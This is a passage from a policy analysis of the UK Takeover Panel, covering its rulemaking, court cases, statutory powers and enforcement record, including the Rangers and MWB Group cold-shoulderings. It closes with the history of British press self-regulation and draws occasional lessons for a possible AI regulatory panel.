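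The same conditions help to explain the Panel's speed. Its statistics for 2023-24 do not include how long rulings take, so the evidence that they are fast is mainly practitioners' experience and the pace of bids. When a leak or price movement obliges a company to announce a possible bid, the Executive expects the announcement "within a matter of minutes", according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Panel Bulletin on possible offer announcements* (2022). Staff who enforce this rule have to be available just as quickly. They can often answer quickly because the question is narrow, the parties must supply the facts, and both sides would usually rather have a definite answer than a perfect one.

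The Panel is much slower when someone disputes the facts. On 31 December 2014, three supporters of the Scottish football club Rangers together bought 16.32 per cent of its shares. The same day, Dave King, a businessman who had wanted to join the board, ordered the purchase of another 14.75 per cent for a company linked to his family trusts. With their existing holdings, the four had 34.05 per cent. The Rangers board complained to the Executive in January 2015, but King denied acting in concert with the others.

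The Executive sent preliminary findings within six months but did not formally rule against King until 7 June 2016. The Hearings Committee heard the case that November and took a week to uphold the ruling. The Appeal Board heard King's appeal in March 2017 and dismissed it, more than two years after the complaint. Emails between King and one of the supporters were critical to proving the case. In one email to the club, King described a "consortium", and he later stressed that he had put the word in quotation marks. The committee replied that even a loose group could be acting in concert if its members cooperated for a common purpose.

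Sagayam says the Executive is nimble in everyday regulation but rigorous in contested cases, sometimes "at the expense of timeliness". Disciplinary cases can take longer still, as MWB Group's did. An AI panel would probably also face some questions it could answer quickly and others that would take longer. A developer could quickly supply the facts needed to decide whether a small update counts as a new model under the panel's rules, but it might not know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

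### How the Code changes

The Code Committee has five to twelve members and decides by majority vote. The Takeover Panel's *Code Committee Terms of Reference* (2025) allows it to ask the Panel's staff for information, but not for confidential details of a case in progress. This restriction makes it harder to shape a rule around a particular bid, although the lawyers and fund managers on the committee may know about bids through their own firms.

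A rule change normally starts with the Executive, which sees where the rules cause trouble. Under the Takeover Panel's *Procedures for Amending the Takeover Code* (2024), the staff write a paper on the case for change, including the likely result of doing nothing. If the committee agrees, it publishes draft wording and usually allows one or two months for comments. It normally considers the responses within another two months, then publishes its reasons and the final text. It also publishes each response unless the respondent objects or disclosure would harm someone else.

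In exceptional cases, for example to close a loophole, the committee can change the Code immediately and consult afterwards. It can make minor changes, and those that follow from new legislation, without consultation. In December 2023 it used this power to exempt certain rescues of clearing houses, the firms that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, from the mandatory offer requirement.

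A recent set of amendments took effect about seven months after the committee began consulting on them. In July 2025 the committee consulted on how the Code should apply to share buybacks, stock market flotations, and companies with "dual-class" shares, which typically give a founder extra votes. Comments were due by 26 September, according to Mondaq's *Takeover Panel consultation and new Practice Statements*. The committee published the final rules in December with only minor changes, and they took effect on 4 February 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Public M&A monthly activity update December 2025* (2026).

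The committee has sometimes moved faster than this. It began consulting on new rules about what bidders must disclose of their intentions on 19 September 2017, and the rules took effect less than four months later, on 8 January 2018, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *UK Takeover Code Update*. It has also moved more slowly. The changes that followed Kraft's purchase of Cadbury took more than fifteen months from the first consultation. They needed a second consultation, in which 57 respondents commented on the draft rules, according to the Takeover Panel's *RS 2011/1* (2011). Few legislatures could match even the slower pace, but seven months is a long time in frontier AI. An AI panel would probably need the emergency procedure more often than the Takeover Panel does, so it would more often bind companies to rules before consulting them.

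### Private guidance and weak precedent

Besides the Code, advisers need to know the practice statements in which the Executive explains how it usually applies a rule. One deals with investors' fear that they might have to make a mandatory offer if they joined forces to put pressure on a company's directors. The Executive explained that this could happen only if they sought control of the board and then bought shares that took their joint holding to 30 per cent, or added to a joint holding already above it. Panel Bulletins, introduced in 2021, remind advisers of existing rules without changing how the Executive interprets them.

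None of this guidance is binding, even on the Executive. Each ruling depends on the facts of its case, and most of the Executive's rulings stay private. An outsider can therefore read the whole Code and still not know how the Panel will apply it. Sagayam, who admires the system, concedes that it can be challenging for people unfamiliar with it and warns that reading the rules without understanding their spirit can lead to wrong conclusions. Firms that advise on bids every month have an advantage, especially if they have staff who have returned from secondments to the Panel.

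On 9 July 2026, the Code Committee opened a consultation on amendments to the Code. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom Takeover Panel consultation miscellaneous Code amendments* (2026) calls the proposals "housekeeping", meant partly to write the Panel's existing practice into the rules. One of them concerns agreements that stop a shareholder from selling shares but leave it free to buy more. The Panel has long taken the view that such an agreement can make the shareholder and the company's directors a group acting in concert, according to Stephenson Harwood's *UK Takeovers* (2026), and the amendment would make this clear in the Code. Another proposal would move some of the guidance on investors acting together out of the Code and into a practice statement, though the Panel says that its practice will not change.

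The Panel argues in its defence that flexible rules and early consultation let the parties learn how the rules apply to them in time to act. It publishes the Hearings Committee's rulings, and anyone can ask for guidance without giving names. The Companies Act restricts what it may disclose about the businesses it deals with. Secrecy is necessary before a bid becomes public, since a leaked ruling could move the share price. There is less reason for it once the bid is over, and the Panel could then publish more of its staff's reasoning with the names removed. An AI panel would find that harder, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one had asked.

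## What the Companies Act 2006 added and how the courts treat the Panel

A company that has lost before the Takeover Appeal Board can still seek judicial review, in which English judges check whether a public body has acted lawfully and fairly but do not decide the original question again. Until 1986 it was unclear whether the Panel counted as a public body for this purpose, because Parliament had given it no powers.

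### Datafin and the bid in progress

The Court of Appeal gave the answer in *R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers ex parte Datafin plc* (1987), or *Datafin*. In November 1986, Norton Opax and Datafin were competing to buy McCorquodale, a printing company. Norton Opax was offering its own shares or 303.3p in cash for each McCorquodale share. Datafin, a company that some of McCorquodale's managers had formed, was offering 315p. Just after Datafin made its final offer, the Kuwait Investment Office bought about 2.4 million McCorquodale shares at 315.5p and accepted Norton Opax's offer for them. The Kuwait office had helped to underwrite that offer and would earn about £350,000 in fees if the offer succeeded but only £35,000 if it failed.

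Datafin complained that the Kuwait office and Norton Opax were acting in concert, and that Norton Opax had therefore in effect paid more than its cash price without raising its offer to the other shareholders. On 24 November the Panel rejected the complaint, finding that the Kuwait office had bought the shares as a genuine investment. The next morning a High Court judge refused Datafin permission to challenge the ruling, and that afternoon the Court of Appeal began hearing the case. It rejected Datafin's challenge within a week and gave its reasons on 5 December.

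The Panel had argued that judges could review only bodies that drew their power from legislation or from the Crown's prerogative powers. It said that if it ever abused its position, it would lose the City's support or Parliament would step in. Sir John Donaldson, the presiding judge, asked how long that would take and who would help the victims in the meantime. The court considered what the Panel did as well as where its power came from. The Panel's rules applied to everyone who bid for a public company, whether or not they had agreed to them, and Lord Justice Lloyd noted that the City was not a club that people could join or not as they liked. The government had left detailed takeover provisions out of its own rules because it relied on the Code. A company that breached the Code could also lose its Stock Exchange listing, which the Exchange granted under statutory powers.

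The court therefore held that it could review the Panel because the Panel performed a public function. *Datafin Redux*, published on Administrative Law Matters, notes that judges have since called this test very broad, and even question-begging. A British AI panel probably could not avoid judicial review just by having no statutory basis, at least if the government relied on it.

The Panel had also warned that even a hopeless lawsuit would unsettle the market while it lasted. Donaldson therefore limited what a lawsuit could achieve. The Panel's rulings would stand until a court set them aside, and everyone should ignore applications for permission to challenge them. He expected the court's relationship with the Panel to be "historic rather than contemporaneous", meaning that the court would normally let the bid run its course and declare the correct position afterwards if the Panel had made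 a mistake, so that the Panel would not repeat it. He expected judges to quash a ruling only if the Panel had acted unfairly.

A target's directors might want three more weeks to find a friendlier bidder. If a lawsuit froze the bid, they would have reason to sue even with a weak case, because the legal costs would be small next to the value of the company. Under Datafin the bid's timetable keeps running, so they gain no time by suing. The drawback is that a bidder that loses a company because of a mistaken Panel ruling may get only a declaration that it was right.

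Donaldson relied partly on the fact that thousands of outsiders trade shares assuming the Panel's rulings are valid. If an AI panel blocked a model's release, far fewer people would have acted on its ruling, so a court would have less reason to wait before intervening.

### The Guinness challenge

The Court of Appeal returned to the subject two years later, in a dispute about the brewer Guinness's 1986 purchase of Distillers. The Panel had lacked the evidence to intervene during the bid. More than a year afterwards, it decided to examine one aspect of the bid, and twice refused Guinness's request to postpone the hearing. Guinness argued that this was unfair.

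In *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Guinness Plc* (1988), Lord Donaldson said in the Court of Appeal that academic writers had misunderstood *Datafin*. He explained that the court's reluctance to intervene applied while a bid was in progress, and that there was no similar objection to reviewing the Panel's actions once the bid was over. When the Panel disciplined someone, the court would be in its "traditional position of protecting the individual from any abuse of power". He suggested that judges should simply ask whether something had gone wrong that was serious enough to require them to intervene.

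Guinness still lost its case. Mukwiri reports in *The Myth of Tactical Litigation in UK Takeovers* that the court called the Panel's decision "insensitive and unwise" but let it stand. The Court of Appeal also declined to intervene in Fayed, a later challenge reported in 1992. Judges were evidently prepared to examine the Panel's fairness closely, but a party needed to show more than poor judgment to win.

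### Why Parliament legislated

The Panel was content with this position, but the European Union required legislation. The European Commission wanted minimum standards for takeovers across Europe, and its first official draft, in 1989, borrowed heavily from the Code. The Panel objected more to the legal status that a directive would give its rules than to their content. If the Code became law, the losing side in a bid might be able to sue over its interpretation.

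Practitioners shared this fear. The Lawyer's *EC takeover directive meets opposition* reported that Datafin had effectively removed the scope for tactical litigation, meaning lawsuits brought to delay or obstruct a bid. CMS Law-Now's *The Thirteenth Directive on Company Law, concerning takeover bids* (2000) warned that if the law left any opening for a lawsuit, someone in a contested bid would use it. The United States, where lawsuits commonly accompany takeovers, was the example to avoid. In 1999 the Panel still maintained that the only way to eliminate the risk was to have no directive.

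Mukwiri argues that the Panel had little evidence for its fear and was mainly worried about losing control of its policies. That seems a little harsh, because nobody could sue for breach of the Code before it became law, and the Panel could not know how judges would treat it afterwards.

The EU adopted the Takeovers Directive in April 2004 and gave member states until 20 May 2006 to implement it, according to the official notes on Part 28 of the Companies Act. By then the Panel had dropped its opposition, largely because the final text left national courts free to decline to hear cases during a bid. In January 2005 ministers told the House of Lords (2005) that the Panel would gain the power to make statutory rules but remain free to decide its own constitution. According to CMS's *The new takeovers regime*, temporary regulations introduced the new enforcement powers in May 2006, at first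 only for bids that the Directive covered. The Act replaced these regulations in April 2007.

### What the Panel gained, power by power

The law had always given the Panel some help. An Act of 2000, for example, let the financial regulator make rules endorsing the Code. The Companies Act 2006 repealed that provision and gave the Panel powers of its own.

Before 2006, the Code stated that it "has not, and does not seek to have, the force of law". Section 943 of the Act requires the Panel to make rules that put certain general principles into effect, and allows it to make other rules about any transaction that may affect who controls a company. The rules must specify a percentage as the threshold for control, but the Panel still chooses the figure, which is 30 per cent.

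Section 945 makes the Panel's rulings legally binding, subject to review and appeal. Previously, firms obeyed them mainly because they could otherwise lose their professional membership or their access to the market. Section 946 allows the rules to give the Panel the power to order someone to stop doing something, even while it is still deciding whether the conduct breaks the Code. The Panel had long given such orders, which Donaldson compared to a referee blowing a whistle, but anyone who did not need the City's goodwill could ignore them.

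Section 947 filled a more serious gap by giving the Panel the power to demand information. The Panel could always question the firms that depended on it, but it had needed the Board of Trade to investigate Pergamon in 1969, and it lacked the evidence to act against Guinness during the Distillers bid. It can now require anyone to produce documents or information that it reasonably needs, unless the material is legally privileged. In return, prosecutors generally cannot use a person's compelled statements against him at a criminal trial, and anyone who unlawfully discloses confidential information given to the Panel can go to prison for up to two years.

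The Panel could already reprimand offenders, censure them publicly and ask other bodies to act against them. Section 952 lets it write sanctions into its rules, including new ones such as fines, but it must first consult on and publish a policy for using any new sanction. Section 954 lets it order compensation, as it did against the former MWB Group managers. Previously, it could not create an enforceable debt. This power covers only breaches of rules that require someone to pay money, so a buyer who should have made a mandatory offer at £3 a share may have to compensate the shareholders who never received it, but a bidder who makes a misleading promise about a factory, as Kraft did, owes the workers nothing under this section.

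Section 955 allows the Panel to ask the High Court, or the Court of Session in Scotland, to enforce its rules and its demands for information. The court can make any order it thinks fit, and a person who defies a court order risks prison for contempt. The Panel first used the section against Dave King in the Rangers case. Before the Act, the Panel had no statutory right to ask a court for enforcement, and as an unincorporated association it had no legal personality of its own. Private Funds CFO, a trade publication, reported in 2007 that some observers thought the Panel more powerful than at any time in its 39-year history.

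Only the Panel can use section 955, so a rival bidder who believes the other side is breaking the Code cannot ask a judge for an injunction. Section 956 prevents people from suing for damages for breach of statutory duty under the Code, and it keeps a completed deal valid even if a party broke the rules. Parliament added these protections, which were unnecessary while the Code was not law, to block lawsuits that the Act might otherwise have made possible.

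Section 961 protects the Panel, its members and its staff from claims for damages, except in cases of bad faith or breaches of human rights. No statute had given them this immunity before. Mukwiri thinks the section should end the Panel's fears, and gives the example of depositors who sued the Bank of England after the bank BCCI collapsed. The example does not quite work, because those depositors alleged bad faith, so section 961 would not have stopped them.

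The remaining powers concern money. The market already paid for the Panel before the Act, but section 957 lets the Panel charge fees under its statutory rules and recover unpaid ones as debts. Section 958 lets a minister impose a levy on share trades, or on people with a substantial interest in the Panel's work. Since the Panel raised the existing levy in 2024, the minister's power seems to be a fallback in case the market refuses to pay.

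### What democratic control remains

The Companies Act 2006 gives ministers no power to approve or veto a rule, overturn a ruling or dismiss a member of the Panel. The Act's official notes describe the Panel as retaining "considerable autonomy" over its constitution and appointments. New rules do not go before Parliament either, though nobody can breach a rule until the Panel has made the text available.

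The Act itself requires the people who write the rules to be separate from those who hear reviews and appeals. Besides the levy, the minister's main power is to change the list of bodies with which the Panel may share confidential information. The Panel must publish an annual report with its accounts, but the Act does not require it to present the report to Parliament.

Parliament was much more suspicious of ministers than of the Panel. The same bill originally included a power for ministers to amend company law by order, and a House of Lords committee recommended removing it, according to a paper from CIAJ, a Canadian legal institute. Ministers' orders could have changed Acts of Parliament, whereas the Panel can make rules only within its own field. Still, the Panel received its power to legislate with fewer checks than ministers usually face.

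Parliament can always amend the Act, and the Panel knows this. It reviewed its rules after the Cadbury affair even though no minister could order it to. That kind of pressure may be enough for a body whose rules mostly concern fairness between shareholders, but relying on it would be harder to defend if a panel's rules determined which AI risks the public had to accept.

### Whether the lawsuits came

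The best evidence on litigation comes from Morley's (2017) Durham University doctoral thesis, *Takeover Litigation*. She searched for reported takeover cases in England and Wales from 1960 to November 2016 and found 43, of which claimants won 12. There were eleven cases in the 1990s, eight in the 2000s and six from 2010 to the end of her search, so there was no visible rise after the change to statute. Only three of the 43 were judicial reviews, presumably Datafin, Guinness and Fayed.

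Between 2010 and 2015, Morley found five cases against 2,060 takeovers, or about one in 400. The true rate for bids under the Code is probably higher, because her total comes from national statistics on mergers and acquisitions and is several times the number of bids the Panel usually handles. But even with only 60 relevant bids a year, five cases would be less than 2 per cent. In the American studies she used for comparison, 87 per cent of takeovers led to litigation. Her search could not find lawsuits dropped before judgment, though the practitioners she interviewed said they rarely saw lawsuits or even threats of them.

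The Panel is only one reason for this difference. Morley also cites the wider grounds on which American shareholders can sue their directors, class actions, in which one lawsuit represents many shareholders, and different attitudes to litigation. British takeover cases were already rare before Datafin, with only four in the 1970s. Her figures show that a statutory panel can avoid many lawsuits in a country where shareholders seldom sue, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen to an AI panel in the United States.

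There is less evidence from the years since 2016, but it supports the same conclusion. The Act directs disputes through the Panel's own review and appeal before they reach a court, and the Hearings Committee's short list of recent cases suggests that very few disputes reach even the review stage.

Brexit removed Britain's obligation to have a takeover statute, but the government kept it. Regulations that took effect at the end of 2020 copied the relevant parts of the Directive into the Companies Act, according to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Takeovers (Amendment) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* (2019). Both Houses had to approve the regulations because they affected the terms on which the Panel makes law, although neither House votes on the Code. The main practical change was that the Panel and European regulators stopped sharing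 responsibility for certain companies registered in one country and listed on a stock market in another. The department expected this to affect about 25 European companies and 10 British ones.

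## How the Panel punishes, and its enforcement record

When someone breaks the Code, the Panel first tries to put the other shareholders in the position they should have been in. A buyer who has gone past 30 per cent without making a mandatory offer normally has to make one. For an honest mistake, the Panel may accept a lesser remedy. In November 2015 it ordered shareholders in Asia Resource Minerals to sell shares until they were back below the threshold, according to PLC Magazine's *Takeover Panel sanctions* (2024). The Panel decides separately whether to punish, and few breaches lead to anything worse than a letter.

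### From a private letter to the cold shoulder

The Panel has several sanctions, none of which is a fine. The mildest is what it calls an educational or warning letter, followed by private censure and then public censure, in which it names the offender. It can also report someone to another regulator or a professional body, or withdraw a special status it has granted, such as the exempt status of some traders and fund managers.

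The staff do not often use even the mild sanctions. In 2023-24, a year with 61 firm offers, the Takeover Panel issued two private censures and one educational or warning letter. In 2016-17, when there were 52 offers, it issued one letter of censure and 17 educational or warning letters, according to Mondaq's *Takeover Panel publishes 2016/17 Annual Report and Accounts* (2017). Advisers may have become more careful, or the staff may have started dealing with small errors by telephone.

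The heaviest sanction is cold-shouldering, which the official notes on *Section 952* of the Companies Act reserve for "particularly flagrant breaches". The Hearings Committee publishes a statement that, in its opinion, a named person is unlikely to comply with the Code. The statement itself forbids nothing, but takes effect through a rule of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the public agency that licenses British banks, brokers and investment firms. That rule, *MAR 4.3 Support of the Takeover Panel's Functions*, bars a licensed firm from acting for anyone in a transaction covered by the Code if the firm has reasonable grounds to believe that the person is not complying, or is unlikely to comply, with the Code. The FCA expects firms to refuse to act for anyone the Panel has named in such a statement.

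A cold-shouldered investor who wants to make a cash bid for a listed company needs a broker to buy shares in the market. The Code also requires a suitable third party, such as his bank, to confirm that he has the money. If the broker and the bank are licensed in Britain, both must turn him away. They are gatekeepers, meaning that he needs their services and the regulator can require them to refuse him.

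The ban lasts for a set period and covers only transactions under the Code, so the same bank can still manage the investor's savings or give him a mortgage, and a law firm can still defend him in legal proceedings. The Panel can also let a firm act for him in a particular transaction.

The FCA rule also applies to people the Panel has never named. If a bank has good reason to think its client is secretly buying shares through friends, it must immediately stop acting for him in the takeover. This duty probably prevents more breaches than the published bans do. Licensed firms must also give the Panel any documents it requests, except legally protected ones.

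The bankers and company directors on the Panel's Hearings Committee choose the punishment, but the Panel cannot take away a bank's licence. It relies on the FCA, a state regulator that can close firms down, to make City firms observe a ban. After the MWB Group case, the FCA's *Statement on Takeover Panel cold-shoulderings in the matter of MWB Group Holdings* (2024) listed the ten people concerned and warned firms that dealing with them on takeovers could lead to enforcement action.

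### Five cases since 1968

Published counts of cold-shoulderings differ, mostly because some count cases and others count people. PLC Magazine calls MWB Group the fifth case, and HSF Kramer's *Cold shoulder ruling for breaches of the Takeover Code* (2019) counts Dave King of Rangers as the fourth. Bloomberg's *Takeover Panel Bans 10 From London Mergers in Rare Cold Shoulder* (2024) counts eight people before the ten at MWB Group, for a total of eighteen. But One Essex Court, a barristers' chambers that acted for the Executive in the third case, describes the two bans in that case as the fifth and sixth. Adding King's ban would make seven before MWB Group and seventeen in all.

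The second case involved three people, the third involved two, and the fourth involved one. The two totals therefore differ only over whether one person or two were involved in the first case, which came more than twenty years before the second.

The Panel had other ways to punish in its early decades. In 1989, three years after Guinness bought Distillers, it ruled that Guinness had broken the Code during the bid and should compensate former Distillers shareholders. The Panel could not yet sue for the money, but Guinness was a large listed company that would need London's banks and investors again, so it had good reason to comply. The Panel did not award compensation again until the MWB Group case, according to a lawyer quoted in The Global Legal Post's *Two Swiss lawyers sanctioned by UK Takeover Panel for role in MWB*.

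The second cold-shouldering came in 2010. Brian Myerson had lost his seat on the board of Principle Capital Investment Trust, a fund his firm had founded. In March 2009 he and two associates, Brian Padgett and Daniel Posen, secretly worked together to buy 6.7 million of the trust's shares, according to City AM's *Myerson banned from M&A work for secret takeover plan*. The three then controlled more than 30 per cent of the trust, and the Panel found that they had deliberately tried to avoid making a mandatory offer.

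On 30 April 2010, the Hearings Committee banned all three for three years. Myerson denied any wrongdoing, but the Takeover Appeal Board upheld the bans by mid-July, according to Brick Court Chambers (2010). The whole process took about sixteen months from the purchases, making this by far the fastest of the recent contested cases.

In the third case, the committee punished two men for lying to the Executive, which had been investigating whether they had broken the mandatory offer rule. Bob Morton was a veteran financier, and John Garner ran an online retailer in which Morton's family companies had invested. Sagayam notes that they had not broken the rule. But both had "lied systematically" to the Executive, in the words of Burges Salmon's *Takeover Code* (2017), and so had broken a separate rule about dealing honestly with the Panel. The committee decided in December 2016 to ban Morton for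 six years and Garner for two, and announced the bans on 10 January 2017. Morton's is the longest fixed ban in any of these cases.

The Panel had censured Morton three times before, according to Thrings' *Serial AIM Investor Cold Shouldered by the Panel*, and the deception this time included a back-dated promissory note.

### Four years to get an offer out of Dave King

King's dispute with the Panel showed how long a determined person could resist it. On 31 December 2014, he and three other Rangers supporters ordered the shares that took them past 30 per cent. One of the three, George Letham, had reminded him by email that day to keep the total below that level, "otherwise we will have to make a mandatory offer". King ordered more shares than Letham had suggested, without consulting the Executive.

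On 9 January 2015 a member of the Executive telephoned King in South Africa. King denied having discussed the purchases with Letham in advance. When the Executive later asked for his emails, he said he had deleted them and could not recover them. The Executive instead got the critical emails from King's London broker, Cantor Fitzgerald, according to the Takeover Panel's *Ruling of the Hearings Committee* (2019).

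The Executive and the Hearings Committee both ruled against King. On 13 March 2017 the Appeal Board dismissed his appeal and gave him until 12 April to announce an offer to the other shareholders at 20 pence a share. He did not, and the next day, for the first time, the Panel asked a court to enforce one of its rulings, applying to the Court of Session in Edinburgh, according to Thrings (2017).

King told the court that the shares belonged to a family trust run by independent trustees and that he could not access its money. A judge rejected this in December 2017 and ordered him to make the offer. An appeal court agreed on 28 February 2018, finding that he controlled the funds. A month later a South African company owned by a King family trust announced an offer, and the money for it had been found fairly quickly.

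Even then the shareholders received no offer they could accept. The announcement lacked the third-party confirmation that the cash was available, and King had no British assets. To satisfy a suitable bank, he would have to bring the money into Britain, which required approval from the South African authorities. He first raised this problem with the Executive three days before the deadline for sending out the offer document. On 27 April 2018 the Panel began proceedings for contempt of court.

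That November, the court adjourned the case partway through King's evidence in return for his promise to make a proper offer by 25 January 2019. The South African approval came within six weeks, and he published the offer on the last permitted day.

The offer then failed because acceptances took King's group to only 47.12 per cent of the votes, and it needed more than half. For most of the four years, the shares appear to have traded well above 20 pence. The Takeover Panel found no clear evidence that the delay had significantly harmed shareholders. The Panel had gone to court chiefly to establish that nobody could ignore its rulings, and it succeeded.

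In October 2019, almost five years after the purchases, the Hearings Committee cold-shouldered King for four years. The Executive had asked for at least five, but the committee took into account his clean record and accepted that he had put money into Rangers out of love for the club. It still concluded that he complied with the Code only when a court forced him to. The ban applied to King personally and did not stop Rangers from using City firms.

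### MWB Group and the unpaid £44.8 million

The breach at MWB Group happened five years before King's and took much longer to punish. The group's chief executive, Richard Balfour-Lynn, its joint finance director, Jagtar Singh, and Richard Aspland-Robinson, a director of a subsidiary, wanted control of the company without paying for everyone else's shares. They and their associates openly held just under 30 per cent.

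In January 2010 MWB issued new shares. Its independent shareholders voted to waive any mandatory offer on the understanding that the group would then hold 33.51 per cent, when it would actually hold 50.33 per cent. PLC Magazine reports that the Panel found the waiver had been obtained dishonestly. The conspirators had therefore used one of the Panel's safeguards, the vote of independent shareholders, to make their position look legitimate.

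Two offshore companies held the hidden shares. One belonged to Balfour-Lynn's uncle, Jeffrey Eker, and the other to Aspland-Robinson, but the three executives had supplied the money. The companies used the name of Audley Capital, a London investment adviser, so outsiders believed an independent investor controlled about 15 per cent of MWB. The owners later appeared to sell both companies. According to the Executive's account in the Takeover Panel's *Rulings of the Hearings Committee* (2024), Balfour-Lynn and Singh's wife indirectly provided the purchase money, which passed through a chain of intermediaries and back to the sellers. The committee found that the sales were shams.

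Pyrrho Investments, a Hong Kong-based family fund that owned 24.4 per cent of MWB, exposed the scheme when it complained to the Panel on 15 December 2011. The Executive brought proceedings eleven years later, on 16 December 2022. It blamed the delay on layers of offshore companies and repeated lies from the people it questioned, and said that help from the Swiss financial regulator had been critical. Its statement of facts ran to 910 pages.

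The committee's formal test is whether a breach is more likely than not, but the Takeover Panel says it needs compelling evidence before finding that someone deliberately misled the public or lied to a regulator. In the MWB case, the evidence was strong enough that neither Balfour-Lynn nor Singh seriously disputed the facts, and Eker admitted everything before the hearing.

The hearing still took fifteen days in the autumn of 2023 and another day in January 2024. The committee cold-shouldered ten people, more than in all the earlier cases combined. According to the Takeover Panel's *Executive Statement on MWB Group Holdings plc* (2024), the bans were five years for Balfour-Lynn and Singh, and four for Aspland-Robinson and for Julian Treger of Audley Capital. Two Swiss lawyers received three years each, and the committee also reported them to their professional body in Geneva. A French investment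 adviser received two years, and Eker and two others received one year each.

The case strained the Panel's finances. Legal fees and the committee's costs came to £2.2 million in 2022-23, and the case cost £4.9 million in 2023-24.

By then the Panel could not order a bid, because MWB had collapsed in November 2012 and no longer existed. Instead, the Panel used its statutory compensation power for the first time. It ordered the three executives to pay 40 pence a share, the price they should have offered in 2010, to everyone outside their group who had held shares at the time, less whatever those people had received from selling.

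Balfour-Lynn appealed, arguing that the shareholders had lost nothing because to get 40 pence they would have had to give up shares of the same value. The Takeover Appeal Board (2024) rejected this argument in July 2024 because the shareholders had lost the chance to accept cash while investors did not know who controlled the company. The shares of those who kept them then became worthless.

The compensation was at most about £33 million before interest. Interest raised the demand to almost £44 million, and the cost of administering the scheme brought it to £44.8 million. The executives missed the first payment deadline, 13 August 2024, and a week later the Panel went to the High Court, only the second time it had asked a court to enforce a ruling. They missed the other three deadlines while the case was pending. On 28 November, in a judgment by Briggs (2024), the court ordered the three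 men to pay.

There was little left to collect. Singh and Aspland-Robinson had both gone bankrupt in 2022, before the Executive brought its case, and the judge left open whether the shareholders could claim in those bankruptcies. Balfour-Lynn had offered £2 million over five years, which his wife would have paid, but he withdrew the offer after the Panel's lawyers replied that the money was owed to the shareholders, not the Panel. He told the judge that he had no assets for creditors. Briggs ordered payment anyway, partly because people could otherwise escape the mandatory offer rule by arranging their finances so that they seemed unable to pay.

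Pyrrho, whose complaint had started the investigation thirteen years earlier, petitioned for Balfour-Lynn's bankruptcy, and the county court granted it on 23 January 2025 (The Gazette, *Bankruptcy Orders*, 2025). Balfour-Lynn said afterwards that shareholders "now stand to receive nothing" (Decanter, *English wine mogul bankrupted after stock market scandal*). He had a motive to say so, since he was defending the £2 million offer, but there is no public sign that the shareholders have received any compensation since.

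The Panel does not seem to have cold-shouldered anyone in 2025 or 2026. Six of the ten MWB bans were still in force in December 2026.

### High compliance or weak detection

Five cases in 58 years could mean that very few people commit serious breaches, or that the Panel catches very few of those who do. The more likely explanation depends on the kind of breach.

In an open bid, high compliance is the better explanation. The bidder, the target and any rival watch each other closely, and each has bankers and lawyers who know the Code. Anyone who sends out a document late or offers one shareholder a better price is likely to face a complaint almost at once. The banks also have their own licences to protect. They ask the Executive before acting, which prevents many mistakes.

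The four cases since 2010 all began with suspicions that people were hiding a joint holding, and PLC Magazine says many of the Panel's investigations concern this kind of breach. The Panel has a market surveillance team, but it learned of the Rangers purchases through a complaint from the club's board and of the MWB scheme through Pyrrho. The Hearings Committee acknowledged that the MWB scheme had apparently deceived the Panel, the independent directors and the financial press.

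The proof also depended partly on luck, because King's broker had kept the emails that King said he had deleted. A group that communicated by telephone, or that faced no large and suspicious shareholder, might never have come to the Panel's attention. The small number of cases is therefore weak evidence of how often people secretly gain control of companies.

An AI panel would worry mainly about this second kind of breach. Pyrrho owned almost a quarter of MWB, so it had the motive to investigate and the money to persist. Someone harmed by a developer's concealed test results would probably not know the tests existed, so the panel would have to depend on the developer's employees or on inspectors with access to its computers.

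The record also suggests that cold-shouldering works best on people who want to do more deals. Even a short ban would be disastrous for a large investment bank or a big City law firm, but none of the offenders named in the four recent cases was one. Myerson, who was still an active investor, fought his ban as far as the Appeal Board. None of the ten people at MWB pursued an appeal against their bans, and Balfour-Lynn, by then semi-retired, contested only the compensation.

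King went further and offered to promise never again to take part in a British transaction covered by the Code. He was willing to give up almost everything a ban would take from him, and for longer. He still argued against being cold-shouldered, so the public disgrace evidently mattered to him, but not enough to make him obey the original ruling.

Morton does not fit this theory well. He was a regular investor who expected to need City firms again, yet he lied even after three earlier censures. Repeated dealings seem to make people careful only if they expect the Panel to find out and impose a penalty that hurts, and Morton's earlier censures evidently had not hurt him enough.

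The Panel has to rely on the courts against people who do not need the City. This worked against King because he had money and faced possible imprisonment for contempt, though he made his offer 21 months after the deadline he had ignored. It failed for MWB's shareholders, who won at every stage but were left with claims against three bankrupt men.

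## Why press self-regulation failed in Britain

The bodies that British newspapers set up to regulate themselves could not enforce their decisions in court, unlike the Takeover Panel, which could take Dave King to court when he ignored it. A newspaper that disliked their decisions could also leave. The industry created the first of these bodies in 1953 and has since rebuilt or replaced it three times, each time after an official inquiry found the existing body inadequate.

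### From the General Council to the Press Complaints Commission

In 1946 the House of Commons, worried that a few owners controlled too many newspapers, asked for a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry. In its 1949 report, the commission rejected statutory control as a danger to press freedom and told the industry to set up a General Council of the Press with 25 members, about a fifth of them from outside the industry. The Council would have a code of conduct and hear complaints from anyone.

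The publishers argued over creating a press council for more than three years, according to the Leveson Inquiry's history. The inquiry was a judge-led investigation of the press that reported in 2012. In November 1952 C. J. Simmons, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to create a council by law. The publishers then quickly agreed on a voluntary one, and the government blocked the bill. The Council that opened in 1953 had no outside members and normally heard complaints only from people directly affected by a story. The historian Adrian Bingham calls the publishers' scheme so tame that "it is amazing they got away with it". Simmons warned the Commons that if the Council failed, someone would bring back a bill like his.

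Lord Shawcross, who later chaired the Takeover Panel, led a second Royal Commission on the press, which reported in 1962. He remarked that much of its work might have been unnecessary if the industry had done what the first commission recommended. His commission said the government should create a credible body by law if publishers did not produce one within two years. Publishers acted faster this time, admitting outsiders to the Council and renaming it the Press Council. But newspapers' conduct changed little, and in 1972 a government committee on privacy strongly criticised the Press Council.

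In June 1990 a committee under the barrister Sir David Calcutt proposed a more explicit deadline. It recommended replacing the Press Council with a Press Complaints Commission (PCC), which would have 18 months to prove that voluntary self-regulation could work. David Mellor, a Home Office minister, had already told newspapers that they were drinking in the "last chance saloon". The PCC started work in January 1991. The Leveson Inquiry's *Self-regulation of the press* recounts that Calcutt reviewed the PCC's record two years later, concluded that it had failed and called for a statutory tribunal.

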